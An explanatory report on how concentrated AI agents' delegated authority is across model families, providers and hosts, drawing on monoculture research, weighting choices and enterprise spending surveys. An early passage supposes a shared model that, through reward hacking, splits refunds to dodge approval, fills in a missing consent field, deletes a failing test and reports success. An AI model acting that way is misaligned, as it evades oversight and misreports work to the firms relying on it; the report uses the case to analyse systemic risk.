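# Measuring how far AI agents' authority is concentrated in a few models and providers

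## What it means for delegated authority to be concentrated

Companies increasingly let AI systems take actions for them, such as issuing refunds, changing records and releasing code. The concentration of delegated authority is the degree to which this activity depends on a few AI models and the companies that control them. It can differ a good deal from a supplier's market share, which people often use as a proxy for it.

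A bank, a hospital and a software firm can buy products from three different vendors that all send requests to the same AI model whenever they have to work out what to do next. The bank's product answers complaints and issues refunds, the hospital's rebooks appointments and updates patients' records, and the software firm's fixes bugs and releases the fixes. Each buyer has its own contract, and nothing in the paperwork connects the three.

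Each product is an *agent*, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools, with limited human involvement. According to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), a model that can query infrastructure or restart a service is part of a control loop and no longer just a source of text. *Delegated authority* is the set of actions and decisions that people or firms let an agent carry out for them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes some limits on this authority for accounts on online platforms: the account holder can withdraw the permission, the agent acts under the holder's identity, and it may do only what the holder could already do and has authorised. So the bank's agent has only the authority the bank gives it. How much damage it could do with that authority depends heavily on the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and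 Osindero (2026) distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as executing a trade or deleting a database.

The model underneath is a *foundation model*. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many different tasks. The *provider* is the company that develops the model and usually controls access to it. The *host* is the company whose computers run the model, which may be a cloud firm that had no part in training it. If the host has an outage, all three agents stop. Moving the model to another host starts them again, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the model itself.

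The flaw that matters most here is *misalignment*, a model's tendency to pursue aims or behave in ways that its developers and users did not intend. It can arise through reward hacking, where a system scores well in training by exploiting a loophole instead of doing what the designers wanted. Suppose training has left the shared model with a habit of bypassing any check that blocks a task and then reporting success. The bank's agent splits a large refund into pieces small enough to avoid needing approval, the hospital's agent fills in a missing consent field, and the software firm's agent deletes a test that keeps failing. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a flawed part, not because one has infected another. Each vendor's engineers, looking only at their own logs, would probably mistake it for a local bug.

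### Market share, shared dependence and joint failure

People tend to conflate three questions: whether a few companies dominate the market, whether many organisations depend on the same model, and whether different models would fail together.

Authority can be concentrated in one model even when no company dominates. If the three vendors all use the same open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and each runs its own copy on its own machines, the developer may earn nothing from any of them. Revenue figures would then show no dominant company, even though all three customers depend on one model. Conversely, a dominant provider may sell several model families with different weaknesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring agents, gives this as a reason to expect less correlated failure within a single provider.

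If the bank, the hospital and the software firm instead choose three different providers of equal size, there is no dominant seller and no common model. They may still have a common weakness, because rival models often share a basic design, much of their training data and similar training methods. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes this point, though it puts the risk highest where agents use the same base model. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reported that commercial models from different companies failed or succeeded together more often than chance would predict.

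A competition authority cares most about dominance, meaning whether a company can raise prices, worsen its terms or shut out rivals. To judge that, it needs sales figures and evidence on how easily customers can switch. Someone worried about misalignment cares most about dependence and joint failure. They can still see a serious problem when a supplier is cheap and fair and has competitors eager for its customers, if that supplier's model runs the refunds, the records and the software releases.

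Competition law may not cover joint failure at all. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that the law deters people from coordinating, whereas agents with similar models and overlapping training data can converge on the same behaviour without any agreement between their owners. This gap in the law looks real, although the paper overstates the contrast when it treats correlated human behaviour as always intentional. Hiring managers with the same prejudices, for example, reject the same people without conspiring.

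A provider's market share is a useful indication of dependence, though not a measure of it. Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can do it, so *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many agents will run on a small number of similar models. Most leading agent products already run on three model families. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) treats the resulting systemic risk as a negative externality that market forces won't correct.

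### From operating systems to algorithms

A *monoculture* exists when many users rely on one system, or on systems that behave alike. The term comes from farming, where a region that plants one crop can lose everything to one blight. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States. They argued that worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because the next computer they reached was very likely to be similar to the last.

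The most durable part of their report is its distinction between redundancy and diversification. Redundancy such as a backup generator works well against random faults, but a second computer with the same vulnerability as the first adds no protection against an attack that can reach both. Likewise, a bank that keeps a spare agent on the same model gains no protection from that model's flaws. In the mathematical version in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), when a fleet of agents shares one foundation model, the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that enlarging the fleet doesn't lower.

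Geer and colleagues also saw that remedying a monopoly does not necessarily end a monoculture. Splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company would, they wrote, just produce two monopolies, and people would keep using the same software. They proposed instead that no operating system should exceed 50 percent of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make the system more resilient to viruses and worms, which is a way to create some diversity within a single product.

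In the Windows example, monoculture does harm only after a shock, such as someone writing a worm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also do harm when nothing has broken and the shared system is better than the alternatives.

### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either human, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest person still available on its ranking.

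A small worked case shows what happens. Let there be three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Errors follow the Mallows model, one of the two kinds of ranking noise that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which a ranking becomes less probable with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each wrong pair divides the probability by 2 for a human and by 2.2 for the algorithm. That makes the algorithm slightly better: it puts the best candidate first about 60 percent of the time, against 57 percent for a human. The expected value of a firm's hire is then:

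| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whether its rival uses human evaluators (128.2 against 124.1) or the algorithm (123.9 against 122.7). So both firms adopt it and each gets 123.9, which is less than the 124.1 each would have got if both had kept their human evaluators.

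The reason is that the second firm to hire loses more from sharing the algorithm than the first firm gains. With the algorithm, the first firm's hire is worth 147.8 on average, up 4.9 from 142.9. But when both firms hold the same list, the second firm has to take the second name on it, worth 100 on average. That is 5.4 less than the 105.4 it would get with two independent human lists, which often disagree about who is best, so that the second firm still gets its first choice.

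When one firm already uses the algorithm and the other adopts it too, the second firm gains 1.2 but its rival loses 4.3, so their combined total falls. The total is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human, but neither firm has a reason to be the one that uses the human. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic, where opening a new road can slow every driver down.

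The proof of the general result assumes two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second, and a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm ahead of it is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. But a sufficiently superior algorithm leaves everyone better off. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates the second firm does better by sharing.

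The loss can also be small. It is about 0.2 percent in the table above, and about 4 percent in one of the paper's own examples. With three firms, the paper found a utility of .551 each with the algorithm and .552 without it. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved the first limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (this is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 author is Jon). If no hire has negative value and rankings order any two candidates correctly more often than not, the best possible total is at most twice what self-interested firms achieve. They call this reassuring, and it is compared with an unlimited loss, but it still allows a loss of up to half the best possible total.

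One of the originators of the work on algorithmic monoculture has since become less worried about it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the objection that a shared hiring algorithm locks people out of work. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They find it a stronger objection that separate algorithms gather more information and try out more unfamiliar candidates, but a single system that pooled many algorithms could match that, if someone could build it.

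That reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so that a job one applicant loses goes to another. Agents mostly work without such a limit. If a shared model mishandles refunds at fifty banks, that doesn't spare fifty other banks. The 2021 loss doesn't carry over directly either, because it comes from firms competing for the same candidates, and a bank and a hospital aren't competing for the same thing. The incentive does carry over. Each customer picks the model that works best for it, and the price it pays doesn't reflect the harm that comes from everyone else making the same choice.

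### From one algorithm to foundation models

Bommasani and colleagues applied the monoculture argument to foundation models in the same year. They compared a foundation model to a part used in many makes of car or aircraft, because a defect in the model turns up in everything built on it. Such defects are hard to find beforehand, since much of what a foundation model can do emerges from training rather than from deliberate design.

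In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea of monoculture from firms that use the same system to firms that use similar ones. They studied harm to the people being judged, whereas the 2021 hiring model dealt with harm to the firms. They hypothesized that systems with shared components would fail the same people. Sharing training data generally had that effect. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, and in the image tests, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a common foundation model. These were small classifiers (one task was to spot earrings in photographs of celebrities), so they are a weak guide to today's agents. But the results are a reason not to assume that all the agents on a model will fail at once just because they share it.

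### The order of the work

Measuring the concentration behind the bank, the hospital and the software firm starts with choosing what to count, because counting agents and counting the money they move can give very different results. The next step is to work out how much of that quantity each model or provider accounts for. The raw figures will often name only the vendors, as the bank's invoice does, so the measurer has to trace each product to its model and its host before calculating an index. Even then, the index counts differently named models as separate, and only testing how they behave can show whether they are. The measurer can then estimate how much would go wrong, and in how many places, if one of the models turned out to be misaligned. A regulator, an insurer or the bank itself can then decide how to respond.

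## Choosing what to count and how to weight it

A concentration figure depends on the unit and the weight that the measurer chooses before collecting data. The unit can be a model version, model family, provider or host. The weight is the quantity divided among those units, such as customers, money or tokens (the chunks of text by which providers meter model use).

### Matching the unit to the fault

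A good unit groups together the agents that would fail together, so the choice depends on which fault the measurer is worried about.

A bad update tends to affect one or two versions of a model. In 2025 an update to GPT-4o, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter users and feed their doubts and anger. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, several changes to the model's training had clashed, and OpenAI rolled the update back after three days. Other bad updates affect only the software that serves the model. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on one such fault, which degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours and caused problems when it used tools. In January 2026 another deployment cut the serving capacity for two versions at once, and recovery took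 about four hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026). Only a count by version can show how many agents faults like these would affect, but developers replace versions so often that the count soon becomes outdated.

When the concern is a flaw from shared training, the unit to count is the *model family*. Rolling back to last month's version doesn't help if that version learned the same bad habit from the same data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 leading agent products, most of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Someone worried about misalignment should count these as about three options, even though a buyer comparing products would see 30. Counting by family still rests on a working assumption about which models fail together, since rival models can also share weaknesses.

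When the risk is a compromised or coerced company, the unit to count is the provider. An intruder who controls a provider's systems, or a government with power over its managers, could tamper with every model family the company sells or cut off selected customers. Differences in the families' weaknesses don't reduce this risk, because the same people control all of them.

For outages, the unit to count is the *host*. Outages that coincide are weak evidence of a shared host, so the measurer has to find out where each model runs. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the same day in September 2026, many people suspected a common cloud or network fault. But ITPro reported that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds had no downtime, and SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its own data centre in Memphis.

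Some faults lie outside all of these units. For six weeks in spring 2026, users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three separate changes to the product, none of which affected the underlying models or the API, through which other companies' programs send requests to them. Anyone who blamed the models would have greatly overestimated how many agents were at risk.

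### One model on twenty hosts

A closed model runs only where its provider allows, so its family, provider and host shares often move together. With open-weight models, these shares can differ widely. Suppose 60 percent of all refund agents run on one open-weight model, split equally among twenty hosts. Each host then runs 3 percent of all refund agents using this model. An outage at one host stops that 3 percent, so host share is a fair measure of the risk from outages. But a flaw from training affects all 60 percent, because every host runs the same model.

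The provider share is harder to interpret for open-weight models. The developer can't switch off copies that others have downloaded, and neither can anyone who coerces the developer. It could put something harmful in the next release, but each host would decide whether and when to install it. A 60 percent provider share based on open-weight models therefore overstates the developer's control over the agents running today, and the measurer should mark such shares as open-weight.

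### The ideal weight

If the purpose is to measure delegated authority, then the ideal weight is authority itself:

share of model *m* = authority of all agents running on *m* ÷ authority of all agents

Suppose there are only two models. Model A handles 900 of every 1,000 tokens, summarising documents and drafting letters, and can't spend any money. Model B handles the other 100 and can release $1 million a day. A has a 90 percent share if we count tokens, but B has all of it if we count the money each model can release. If A goes wrong, a lot of people get bad summaries, whereas if B goes wrong, up to $1 million can leave the account in a day. A regulator that looked only at tokens would have focused mostly on A.

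Different kinds of authority have no common unit. A spending limit is measured in dollars, so adding it to permission to change a patient's record or release code would require someone to put a dollar value on those permissions. It's better to calculate a separate share for each kind of authority than to hide that judgement in a total.

A measure can also count either what an agent is allowed to do or what it normally does. An agent that issues refunds might have a limit of $1 million a day but pay out $20,000 on a typical day. The typical figure is a reasonable guide to losses from ordinary mistakes, but the limit is a better guide to the worst case, because a misaligned model may not stick to its usual pattern. The limit used has to be the one on the daily total, because an agent can get around a limit on each refund by splitting a large refund into smaller ones.

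Some agents run on more than one model. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among providers. If an agent sends 70 percent of its payment decisions to model A and 30 percent to model B, an analyst can divide its authority in the same proportions, and the shares add up to 100 percent. But if A plans each payment and B carries it out, a flaw in either could misdirect all the money. Counting the full amount for each model describes this exposure better, but the shares then add up to more than 100 percent and can't go into a concentration index.

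### Stand-ins for authority

Nobody outside the firms that deploy agents can observe most of this authority, so measurers use substitutes.

| Weight | What it captures | What it misses | Where the data are today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | How many organisations a fault could reach | Size: a bank counts the same as a one-person firm | Surveys |
| Money spent | Commercial reliance on a supplier | Open-weight models that firms run themselves; differences in price | Payment records, for some buyers |
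| Tokens | The volume of work a model does | What the work is for | Gateways (services that pass requests to many models) and some providers |
| Tool calls | Steps in which a model uses other software | The difference between reading a file and deleting a database | Occasional samples from providers |
| Actions without human approval | What can go wrong before a person looks | How much each action matters | Scattered figures from providers |
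| Value the agent may commit | The largest direct financial loss | Harm without a price, such as a wrong medical record | Permission settings inside each firm, rarely public |

The choice of what to count can greatly change the answer, even within one company. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, with the use of ChatGPT. Among users on business plans, 17.3 percent had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 63.3 percent of the output tokens. Among people with personal accounts, fewer than 1 percent had used Codex, but it produced 16.5 percent of the output tokens. These figures cover only OpenAI's own traffic, but the same gap would distort a comparison between providers. If we counted customers, a provider with millions of occasional chat users would look far more important than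 one whose few customers run agents all day.

Counting tokens corrects for that, but it doesn't separate talking from acting. In one week in June 2026, 60.3 percent of turns in Codex used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9 percent of turns in ChatGPT. Johnston and colleagues warn that even tool use is an imperfect sign of agency, because some simple conversations involve a tool and some agentic work involves hardly any tool use.

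Authority can also grow when no measure of volume changes. In release notes from July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude's connection to Microsoft 365, previously limited to search, could now send email and manage calendars. A firm that switched this on gave the model new powers, but its token bill may barely have changed.

### What agents' tool calls do

The most useful provider study so far is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and used Claude to classify each one from its context. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be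 irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement in calls that had none. The measured rate was 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Irreversible actions made up 0.8 percent of this sample, or about 8,000 calls, and if every call gets equal weight, file edits will far outweigh them. Equal weighting would also increase the share of a model popular with programmers just because coding takes many calls.

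Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, and it couldn't tell whether any of the trades went through. That is a serious limit when measuring agents' authority. A provider can see its model request a trade, but the amount at stake may appear only in the records of the customer or the exchange.

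No one can turn these percentages into market shares either, because they describe a sample from one provider. Calculating shares would require call totals from all the major providers, classified in the same way. In its June 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) began to publish monthly data that separate conversations from API traffic. These data help to track changes within Anthropic, but they don't include the totals needed to calculate market shares.

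Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied agents across providers by examining their tools instead of the models. He collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change things, as opposed to reading or analysing them, rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. The number of published tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in about a year. However, downloads measure installations, not use, and don't show which model will use a tool. Stein's figures are therefore good evidence that the total authority of agents is growing, but they don't show how it is distributed among models.

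### Counting what no human approves

Actions taken without human approval look like the best compromise between volume and authority, but it's hard to say what counts as approval. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that users approve 97 percent of the requests they do get. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but users may approve some actions without really reviewing them. When Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6 percent refused it.

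Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have by default used an automated check instead of asking a person for approval. Anthropic's tests found that the check blocks dangerous commands far more often than people do. A measure of concentration should still count the actions it lets through as ones no human approved, because the same provider supplies both the agent and the check.

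Where nobody has logged approvals, a measurer can fall back on how an agent was designed to work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user. For a bank's refund agent they would look something like this:

| Level | User's role | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk decides each refund, and the agent helps on request |
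| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the cases, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and handles the cases but asks the clerk for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it is stuck or a refund needs a signature |
| 5 | Observer | The agent handles everything, and the clerk can only watch or switch it off |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting the agents a firm builds for itself, uses this scale, so some firms may already have a level on file for each agent. Anyone pooling these records would need to check which scale each one uses, because *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists a different scale in which level 2 has the AI as a consultant, whereas level 3 here has the user as the consultant.

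The scale gives only a rough weight, because autonomy is separate from power. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and almost no authority. The levels only rank agents, so they don't justify counting a level 4 agent as twice a level 2 agent. One product can also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues put HubSpot's business agents at levels 1 to 3 while staff are designing them and at level 5 once they run on automatic triggers.

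The scale works better as a filter. A bank could add up the payment limits of its level 4 and level 5 agents for each model they run on. Grouping these levels makes sense because Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none.

### A minimum to report

A concentration report should give shares by model family, to help assess misalignment risk, and by provider, to help assess control. It should calculate each set of shares with at least two weightings. If outages matter too, it should also give shares by host.

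One weight should measure volume, using tokens or spending, and the other should approximate authority as closely as the data allow. A bank or its supervisor can read permission settings, so it can use the value that agents are permitted to commit. An outside researcher will often have only tokens and spending, which can give very different results, and should state that neither measures authority.

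When two weightings give different shares, the report should show both rather than average them. In the two-model example, averaging would give A 45 percent and B 55 percent, which looks like healthy competition even though B controls all the money.

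## Estimating shares from surveys and payment records

Researchers who can't see firms' permission settings can ask firms which AI providers they use, or look at what they pay each one. Both methods can be used to estimate providers' shares, but they give very little information about versions or hosts.

Published figures seem to contradict each other mostly because the sources asked different people different questions. In late summer and autumn 2026, depending on the source, Anthropic took 55 percent of spending, OpenAI was three times as popular as Anthropic, or Google was ahead of OpenAI.

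### Five sources and their questions

The most widely quoted estimate of spending comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives Anthropic 55 percent of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. A year earlier, the firm's estimates were 40, 27 and 21 percent. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a report in China's National Business Daily, the polling company Morning Consult ran the survey behind the new figures. Andreessen Horowitz, a rival venture capital firm, surveyed executives at some of the world's largest companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) uses their answers to put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56 percent.

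Two other sources count customers. Enterprise Technology Research (ETR) asks technology buyers which models they use and plan to keep using. SaaStr, a site for people who run software companies, published ETR's results. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, counts how many of its customers pay each AI company. Its lead economist reports the results every month as the Ramp AI Index, most recently in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

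The news site VentureBeat asked firms which platform they mainly use to coordinate their agents. Marshall (2026) describes the August results in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*.

| Source | Who | When | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Nearly 400 US enterprise decision-makers | September 2026 | Share of API spending | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% |
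| Wang and colleagues | 100 executives at companies with revenue of $500 million or more | Published January 2026 | Share of spending on models | OpenAI about 56% |
| ETR, in SaaStr | About 500 enterprises | March 2026 | Uses the model and plans to continue | OpenAI 56%, Claude 48%, Gemini 40%, Grok 7% |
| Kharazian | US businesses on Ramp | October 2026 | Paid the provider | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3%, any AI vendor 56.8% |
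| Marshall | 162 enterprises with 100 or more employees | August 2026 | Main agent platform | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% |

VentureBeat's question comes closest to measuring delegated authority, because the coordinating platform controls which agents exist and what each may access. It also separates trying a product from depending on it. Of the 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's agent tools, 69 percent made them their main platform, compared with 38 percent of the 45 that used Anthropic's.

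Unfortunately, this is also the shakiest of the five. Microsoft led in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, and the mix of respondents changed each time. Even a perfectly random sample of this size couldn't establish who was ahead. If fractions *p* and *q* of *n* respondents choose the top two options, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap between them is about

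1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) ÷ *n*)

For OpenAI and Google in August, that gives 11.5 percentage points, which is more than the 8.6-point gap between them. The respondents also selected themselves, which adds error that no formula captures.

A survey's wording matters just as much. A month later, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) put Google at 68 percent and OpenAI at 41 percent. But the Google figure was for enterprises that use "Google Cloud or Gemini", so it may include firms that run another company's model on Google's computers. A more basic problem is that enterprises can't report a dependence they don't know about. In the same survey, 27 percent of those that answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

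### Why adoption rates are not market shares

ETR's four figures add up to 151 percent, not 100 percent as market shares would, because an enterprise that uses three models counts three times. SaaStr made the common mistake of presenting them as shares, under headings such as "48% Share".

Ramp's October data show how large the overlap is. Anthropic's 44.8 percent and OpenAI's 40.6 percent add up to 85.4 percent of businesses, but only 56.8 percent paid any AI vendor at all. The extra must be businesses that appear in both counts:

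44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 percent of businesses, at least

At least half of the businesses that paid for AI bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This minimum assumes that every paying business bought from at least one of the two, so the true overlap is larger if any paid only other vendors. The overlap can't exceed OpenAI's share, which is 40.6 percent of all businesses, or 71 percent of those that paid for AI.

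Economists call this *multi-homing*. Wang and colleagues found even more of it among large companies, 81 percent of which were using or testing three or more model families. But a company that writes code with Claude and answers customers with GPT depends on both models and has no backup for either. Payment records don't show whether either model could take over the other's work.

An adoption rate counts a $20 subscription and a million-dollar bill as one customer each, so rescaling the adoption rates to add up to 100 doesn't turn them into shares of spending. Rescaling the rates for Ramp's three named providers gives Anthropic 49 percent and OpenAI 44 percent. But in one week of October, Anthropic received 60.5 percent of AI token spending by businesses on Ramp, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

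Payment records are also incomplete. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's adoption index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. Startups and technology firms are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers. Marshall notes that large enterprises often buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If a hospital group runs its agents on Claude through Amazon's cloud, the payment goes to Amazon.

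Spending also exaggerates the importance of expensive models, because an agent that can issue refunds has the same authority whatever its model costs. According to 岳, open-weight models had 19 percent of US enterprises' token use in September 2026 but only 4 percent of their spending on models. Open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models, which is enough to explain the whole gap.

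The same distortion affects comparisons between closed providers. In autumn 2026, an index of the prices customers actually pay for tokens stood at $0.83 for Anthropic and $0.45 for OpenAI, according to 许's article *AI交易裂缝扩大* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If the two companies handled the same number of tokens at those prices, Anthropic would receive 65 percent of their combined token revenue.

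### Two surveys with different leaders

The estimates differ most for late 2025. Menlo surveyed 495 US decision-makers that November. From their answers, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of enterprise spending on language models and OpenAI had 27 percent. Less than three months later, Andreessen Horowitz published its figure of 56 percent for OpenAI. Its respondents expected OpenAI to have 53 percent in 2026 and Anthropic 18 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

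Menlo, which had invested in Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first, and Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in OpenAI, ranked OpenAI first. Both firms disclosed the conflict of interest. It is a good reason to examine their numbers more closely, but it isn't evidence that either number is wrong, and there are more ordinary explanations for the different rankings to check first.

Timing doesn't explain the difference between the two firms' figures. Andreessen Horowitz published later, and both firms found that Anthropic was gaining, so the later figures should have shown a larger share for Anthropic.

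The choice of respondents does much more to explain why the surveys differ. Wang and colleagues drew their 100 executives from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, which left out startups, including those that sell AI coding tools. Menlo included startups, weighting its results by the scale of each "enterprise and startup application". Coding was Anthropic's strongest area, and Tully and colleagues estimated its share of that market at 54 percent, against 21 percent for OpenAI.

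If this explains the whole gap, then Andreessen Horowitz was right about large companies and Menlo was right about the market as a whole. Other buyers must then have spent a much smaller share of their money on OpenAI, enough to pull its overall share down from 56 to 27 percent. Even if they spent nothing on OpenAI, they would have to make up 52 percent of the market. If they spent 15 percent of their money on it, they would have to make up about 71 percent. That is a large share for startups and smaller firms, though not an absurd one, since a few heavy users account for much of the spending on AI.

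The two firms may also have counted different spending. Menlo's shares cover APIs, and it classes subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise as applications. Andreessen Horowitz reported each provider's share of the "wallet". Its respondents used OpenAI most for general chatbots, searching company knowledge and customer support, and if some of them counted ChatGPT subscriptions, that would raise OpenAI's share. Differences in definition can have a large effect. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compared three widely cited figures for enterprise AI revenue published in 2025 and found that they differed by a factor of 40, although none was wrong.

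Menlo's spending shares are also partly guesswork. Its respondents reported the share of their workloads that used each model, and the firm converted these shares into dollars using the scale of each application and, where it could, public accounts. A few months earlier, Menlo Ventures (2025) had reported shares of 32 percent for Anthropic and 25 percent for OpenAI, which it described as usage and "not spend".

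The figures for open-weight models suggest that the conversion was incomplete. The 2025 report put their share of the market at 11 percent. The 2026 report gives 11 percent as their share of *usage* in 2025, and 6 percent as their share of spending that year. So the 40 percent for Anthropic was probably somewhere between a share of usage and a share of spending. Correcting for this makes little difference. If the three big providers had 94 percent of spending in 2025 instead of 88, split in the same proportions, Anthropic's share would rise to about 43 percent, and most of its growth to 55 percent in 2026 would remain.

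Other data from the period partly support each account. Wang and colleagues cite a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies from YipitData, a market research firm, in which around 85 percent had adopted OpenAI and nearly 55 percent Anthropic. ETR's data also put OpenAI ahead. These adoption rates show that more large companies had adopted OpenAI, but not that it received more of their spending. Ramp's payment data show Anthropic well ahead in spending, but they are from October 2026, a year later, and Ramp's customers include many startups.

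The most likely explanation is that both surveys were roughly right about different buyers. OpenAI led among large, established companies, and Anthropic led once the API bills of coding companies were included. The investors' interests could still have influenced the result without anyone giving a dishonest answer, because including or excluding coding startups may have been enough to change which provider came first.

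The choice between the two depends on whose agents matter. A bank supervisor should start with the figures for large companies, whereas someone worried about AI-written code should start with Menlo's estimate. Neither measures agents' shares specifically. In late 2025, Menlo counted only 16 percent of enterprise deployments and 27 percent of startup deployments as true agents, in which a model plans, acts and adapts to what happens.

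### A few heavy buyers, mostly engineers

Spending is even more concentrated among buyers than among providers. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Kharazian describes these businesses as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The top 1 percent of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, more than 600 times the median firm's $16.32.

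Menlo's survey supports the same conclusion. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the average enterprise spent about 2.5 times what it had planned, while the median spent 1.2 times. A small number of firms must have exceeded their plans by a very large amount.

The 80 percent may be too high for the whole economy. 许 reports a YipitData estimate that the top 1 percent of Anthropic's customers supplied 46 percent of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25 percent a year before. The figures may differ because Ramp's customers include many startups, or because the sources define the top 1 percent differently, since 1 percent of all businesses is a larger group than 1 percent of paying businesses. Either way, a few firms strongly influence any share based on spending.

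That influence can hide what everyone else does. Suppose the top 1 percent of firms supply 80 percent of the money and give Anthropic 65 percent of it, while all the others give Anthropic only 40 percent. Anthropic's overall share is then

0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40 = 60 percent

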